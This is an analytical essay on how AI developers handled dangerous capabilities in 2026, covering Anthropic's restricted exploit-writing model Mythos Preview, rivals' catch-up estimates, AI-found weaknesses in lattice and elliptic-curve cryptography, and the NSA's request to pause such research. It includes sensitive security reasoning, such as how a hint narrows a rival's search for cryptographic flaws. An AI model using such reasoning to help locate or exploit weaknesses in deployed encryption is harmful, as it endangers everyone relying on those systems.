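OpenAI hid how it had trained o1, but anyone could pay to use the model. In 2026 AI companies twice announced a result but restricted access to the model or withheld the technical details. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organizations. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose the affected systems or the methods.

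### What outsiders could check about Mythos

Someone attacking software has to find a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Anthropic said that Mythos was far better at both than earlier models. Nobody could have called the explosion at Hiroshima an exaggeration, but some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because most outsiders could not try Mythos and a company that sells AI has reasons to make its products sound formidable.

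Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

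Part of the dispute had arisen because people confused different versions of Mythos. Some testers had used an early version that was hardly better than GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Several older tests also didn't show the difference, because both models scored close to the maximum.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied some of the independent results. It tests whether a model can carry out an attack on a simulated computer network from start to finish. In one network, Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If Mythos and one other model were equally able and had three successes between them, Mythos would get all three about one time in ten. Luck is a less likely explanation because several other models all failed.

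The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic was giving the partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access program, up to $100 million worth of free use, so the increase may reflect a much larger search as well as a better model. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, widely used and heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. A startup claimed that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding a new one.

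By June, rivals had good evidence that an AI model could write exploits much better than before, but they had learned little about how Anthropic had trained it.

### The models that followed

GPT-5.5 is the best-documented follower. OpenAI had released it by early June. It was about 3 months ahead of the trend but did not match Mythos. Epoch AI's central estimates put it two to four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos, depending on when it came out between early April and early June. OpenAI had probably begun the work before April anyway, since planning, training and testing a large model takes time.

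There is much less evidence about Chinese models. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July article by writers who follow Chinese technology policy. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi k1.5, had released Kimi K3. The article presented K3 as a sign that China was getting close, but it cited no test of how well either model writes exploits. The releases show that Chinese companies were improving their models, but they are poor evidence that those models matched Mythos.

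Anthropic had forecast that others would catch up in 6 to 12 months. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites an unnamed source who said that some estimates put Chinese models overall only 90 days behind American ones. These figures can be converted to dates and compared with Epoch AI's trend.

| Basis | When a rival would match Mythos Preview |
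|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Epoch AI's trend, continued | November 2026 (July 2026 to May 2027) |
| The same trend for a developer 90 days behind it | February 2027 (October 2026 to August 2027) |
| Tang's forecast for China | By the end of December 2026 |

A developer that ignored the announcement and kept improving at the usual rate would have reached Mythos's level around November 2026. A match that month would therefore fit Anthropic's forecast without showing that the announcement had sped anyone up. If a Chinese developer matched Mythos in December, that would be two months before the third row's central date but well inside its interval. Only a match in the spring or early summer of 2026 would have been hard to explain by the trend, and GPT-5.5 fell short of one.

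The trend is also an imperfect baseline for a world without announcements. It began in early 2025, just after o1 and R1, and developers watched each other's releases throughout. Each may have worked faster because of what the others had shown, so the trend may already include some of the effect it is supposed to help measure.

### Looking for redirected effort in China

Dates alone are not enough to settle the matter. Evidence that a company or government changed its plans because of Mythos would help. Nothing comparable to Stalin's decree of August 1945 is publicly known from China.

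ChinaTalk's reporting is mostly about controlling Chinese models. In July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In a speech in Shanghai the same month, Xi Jinping called for monitoring and early warning of AI risks. Neither report describes a laboratory moving staff or computing power into work on software flaws. Tang's forecast shows that Z.ai's leadership was measuring itself against Mythos, as Moonshot had measured K0-math against o1, but a company can compare itself with a rival without changing its work.

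The lack of such evidence is only weak evidence that China hasn't matched Mythos, because a Chinese company would have little reason to publish it. Kurchatov's complaints and Stalin's decree were also secret, and historians read them only decades later. ChinaTalk points out that nobody outside China has a reliable estimate of its computing power, and that a model is in many ways easier to hide than mines and factories. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year with little effort, so China could already have matched Mythos without anyone abroad knowing.

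The clearest reactions to Mythos came from governments and defenders. Anthropic's partners searched their own software for vulnerabilities, and according to ChinaTalk, the White House effectively began requiring approval for new frontier models. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement was at least as much an attention hazard as an idea hazard, and much of the attention came from people who wanted to prevent attacks.

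### The rumours and the lattice papers

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection. It depends on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, take too much computation to solve. The oldest widely used system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A newer family uses elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements. The main ones are based on grids of points called lattices.

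People outside the AI companies expected AI to find weaknesses in encryption before they knew that it had. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the companies were sitting on cryptographic bombshells, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Rumours multiplied over the next few days, some based on a misreading of Aaronson. On 29 November, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such claims, and that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

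Charles Hoskinson, who had seen an Anthropic paper and was one of the people the company had briefed, then gave away the paper's title by accident. He wanted to be able to prove later that he had known of the paper, so he posted a hash of its title, a string of characters that anyone can compute from a text but that nobody can feasibly turn back into it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same string, which confirmed the guess. The title included the type of lattice, the type of algorithm and how fast it ran.

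Anthropic published the paper and several others that evening, 30 November. The main result was a quantum algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind NIST's two main post-quantum standards in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows much more slowly with key size than the exponential growth cryptographers had relied on, but this may only matter for enormous keys. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2<sup>0.3*n*</sup> steps for a key of size *n* and the new one takes 2<sup>(log₂ *n*)³</sup>.

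| Key size *n* | Exponent of the old attack | Exponent of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 307 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,229 | 1,728 |
| 16,384 | 4,915 | 2,744 |

In this example, the new attack is far slower for the two smaller keys and far faster for the largest. The real result follows the same pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the standards in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. It also needs a large quantum computer.

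Publication still gave defenders something to act on. The attack exploits the extra structure that makes NIST's lattices efficient, and Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. CIRG advised users to choose the highest security level they could and asked standards bodies to approve more varied systems. It also thought someone would probably improve the attack soon, which is a drawback of publishing it. Anthropic had shared the results with outside cryptographers on 16 November, which gave them two weeks to look for a practical threat before the method became public.

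### The findings that stayed secret

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It was responding to AI companies' disclosure of discoveries affecting some systems in current use, not to the lattice papers. Tsai (2026) reprints the agency's explanation in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

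The companies had been talking to the government since the summer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had expected to replace their own vulnerable systems in several years, but now planned to do so in the first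 half of 2027.

### What outsiders worked out from a list

The NSA never said which systems were weak, but its advisory listed what operators should look for. The list included elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and did not include RSA. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, concluded the same day in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the secret discovery probably concerned 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a serious quantum threat would require much better quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned any. He took the official assurance that there was no "immediate and widespread" threat as a sign that the attack might be barely practical and very expensive.

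*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the agency might have made the same recommendations without any new attack. Beria had faced the same difficulty in interpreting the MAUD report.

Other clues soon supported Valsorda, though few were independent of him. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin drew a similar conclusion but relied on Valsorda's analysis. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, perhaps because of the advisory itself. The most direct evidence comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers'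 sense of the word.

That sense is much weaker than the ordinary one. The best general attack known on a 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. If an attack took 2<sup>100</sup> steps, it would be more than 200 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, even though a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. Schneier's report is therefore compatible with VandeHei's statement that the companies had not cracked encryption.

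Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Prince may have known something Valsorda did not, or he may have preferred a broad warning because it gets defenders to act while giving a rival fewer clues about where to search.

### What a rival gains from the hint

In December 2026, Wiener's comparison of scientists to codebreakers became almost literal. A rival now knew that AI models could help find real weaknesses in the mathematics of deployed cryptography and had a fair idea which systems to examine.

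Even an unreliable hint about where to look can halve a rival's work. Suppose that one of eight systems has a flaw, and that a thorough search takes the same effort for any system and always finds a flaw if there is one. Without a hint, the rival has to search 4.5 systems on average to find the flaw. A hint that is certain to be right reduces this to one. After a wrong hint, the rival has to search an average of four of the remaining seven systems, for a total of five. If the hint is right only seven times in ten, the average is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.2.

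Knowing that a flaw exists also matters, because a team that finds nothing in a month cannot otherwise tell whether to continue. It will persist longer if it knows that others succeeded. In the earlier formula, this knowledge raises *p*, the estimated chance of success. It has little effect on *V*, the value of success, because every intelligence service already knew what reading other people's messages was worth.

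But much of this was available without any announcement. On 30 November, Schneier's *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) ranked lattice systems as the easiest targets for AI mathematics, followed by elliptic curves and then factoring. He had no inside knowledge. Anthropic's published result was about lattices, and the secret one was apparently about elliptic curves. A capable foreign laboratory could have made the same ranking and started with lattices.

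The joint statement also bears on how much secrecy can achieve. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, presumably because their models had become good enough. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, then in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms a third developer would be likely to find them unaided, and the hint adds less. A rival without models of that quality could not do much with the hint anyway. It would have to wait for a better model, much as Khariton's designers had to wait for plutonium, and knowing which curve to attack would not get it the model any sooner.

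### The NSA's request

The NSA responded by trying to limit the research as well as the publicity. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that, weeks before the rumours began, the agency had asked the two companies to stop and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with it. Reuters sources say Google also paused and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

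According to Geo News, the agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at any significant finding. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the government should decide, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue."

The case for restriction is strongest while vulnerable systems are still in use. An attack on P-256 would work against everyone who had not replaced it, and replacing it everywhere will take years. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Spies cannot steal a result that nobody has produced, and they have fewer ways into a small vetted team than into a large company. The Manhattan Project had much stricter security than an AI company, yet at least two spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb.

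Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted half of this in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She wanted companies to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and work with the security agencies, but she objected to slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. Nobody can assume, either, that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

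Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, made the second point more bluntly when he told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium also failed, although uranium, unlike math, is a material that can be bought.

The effect of a pause depends on the size of the lead. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and compared this with the estimated 90-day Chinese lag. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. However, the general lag between models may not match the lag in cryptography. The companies also keep what they had already found, so the loss would be limited to weaknesses that they have not yet discovered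 and that a rival might discover first.

Goldwasser's distinction seems right for research whose results stay secret. A mathematical weakness exists whether or not an American looks for it, and defenders won't know to replace a flawed system unless they know about the flaw. The NSA's worry about theft is a reason to secure the results better, which the companies say they have done. It would justify a pause only if theft were more likely than independent discovery, and the two companies' separate findings suggest that it isn't.

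### Silence, delay, restriction or publication

Developers used every obvious option in 2026, sometimes for different parts of the same work.

| Choice | Example | What rivals learn | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The cryptography findings until late November | Nothing officially | Nothing, unless someone briefs them privately |
| Delayed announcement without the method | The statements of 2 and 5 December | That weaknesses exist, and roughly where | A reason to replace old systems |
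| Restricted access | Mythos Preview | That the capability exists | A head start for selected organizations |
| Full publication | The lattice papers | The whole method | A result that anyone can check |

If a developer stays silent about a weakness it has discovered, rivals don't get proof that it can be found, but defenders start work later. Suppose the developer stays silent for *S* months after the discovery, defenders need *M* months after the warning to protect their systems, and a rival finds the same weakness *L* months after the discovery. Attackers can then exploit unprotected systems for *S* + *M* − *L* months, if that is more than zero. In an invented example, if the developer stays silent for 6 months, defenders need 12 months to replace the vulnerable system, and a rival takes 15 months to find the weakness, systems are exposed for 3 months.

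An immediate warning avoids the 6 months of silence but may shorten the rival's search. If it saves the rival 2 months, defenders finish a month before the rival succeeds. If it saves the rival 8 months, defenders are exposed for 5. An immediate warning is therefore better whenever it speeds up the rival by less time than the silence would have lasted. In cryptography, waiting also does harm because adversaries already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and replacing a system protects only what people send afterwards.

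Restricting access to Mythos was a reasonable choice. The owner of a piece of software can often repair a flaw within weeks, so even a short head start is useful. Restriction also kept rivals from buying the model's outputs for distillation. It did less for organizations outside the program, and it could not hide that such a model was possible. Elliptic curves are much harder to replace quickly than a piece of software is to repair, because they are built into browsers, phones and servers all over the world. A few selected organizations can't replace them alone, so a warning about them eventually has to be public.

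A public warning is more useful if it names the vulnerable algorithm. NIST's statement of 3 December did not, and Soghoian feared that people acting on partial information would rush into costly changes and take important systems down. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. If the statement had named P-256 without revealing the method, a well-informed rival would have learned little beyond what Valsorda published within hours, and ordinary administrators would have known what to replace first.

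Some researchers expect developers to keep more of their models internal. ChinaTalk asked four of its writers how likely China was to keep a Mythos-class model inside companies and ministries, and they answered 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. Three of them thought a limited release like Project Glasswing was at least as likely as any other outcome. VandeHei reports that the US administration has already rejected or pulled back several models before release. A capability can therefore exist for months without a public demonstration.

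Such secrets are hard to keep for long because too many people have to know them. Companies brief officials and outside cryptographers, staff notice when a line of research stops, and some of them talk to reporters. Outsiders also draw conclusions from silence, as Flerov did in 1942. Aaronson had no announcement to go on when he wrote that the companies must be holding something back. Leaks reach attentive specialists and intelligence services before they reach the hospitals and town councils that depend on the same encryption, which hear when their suppliers do.
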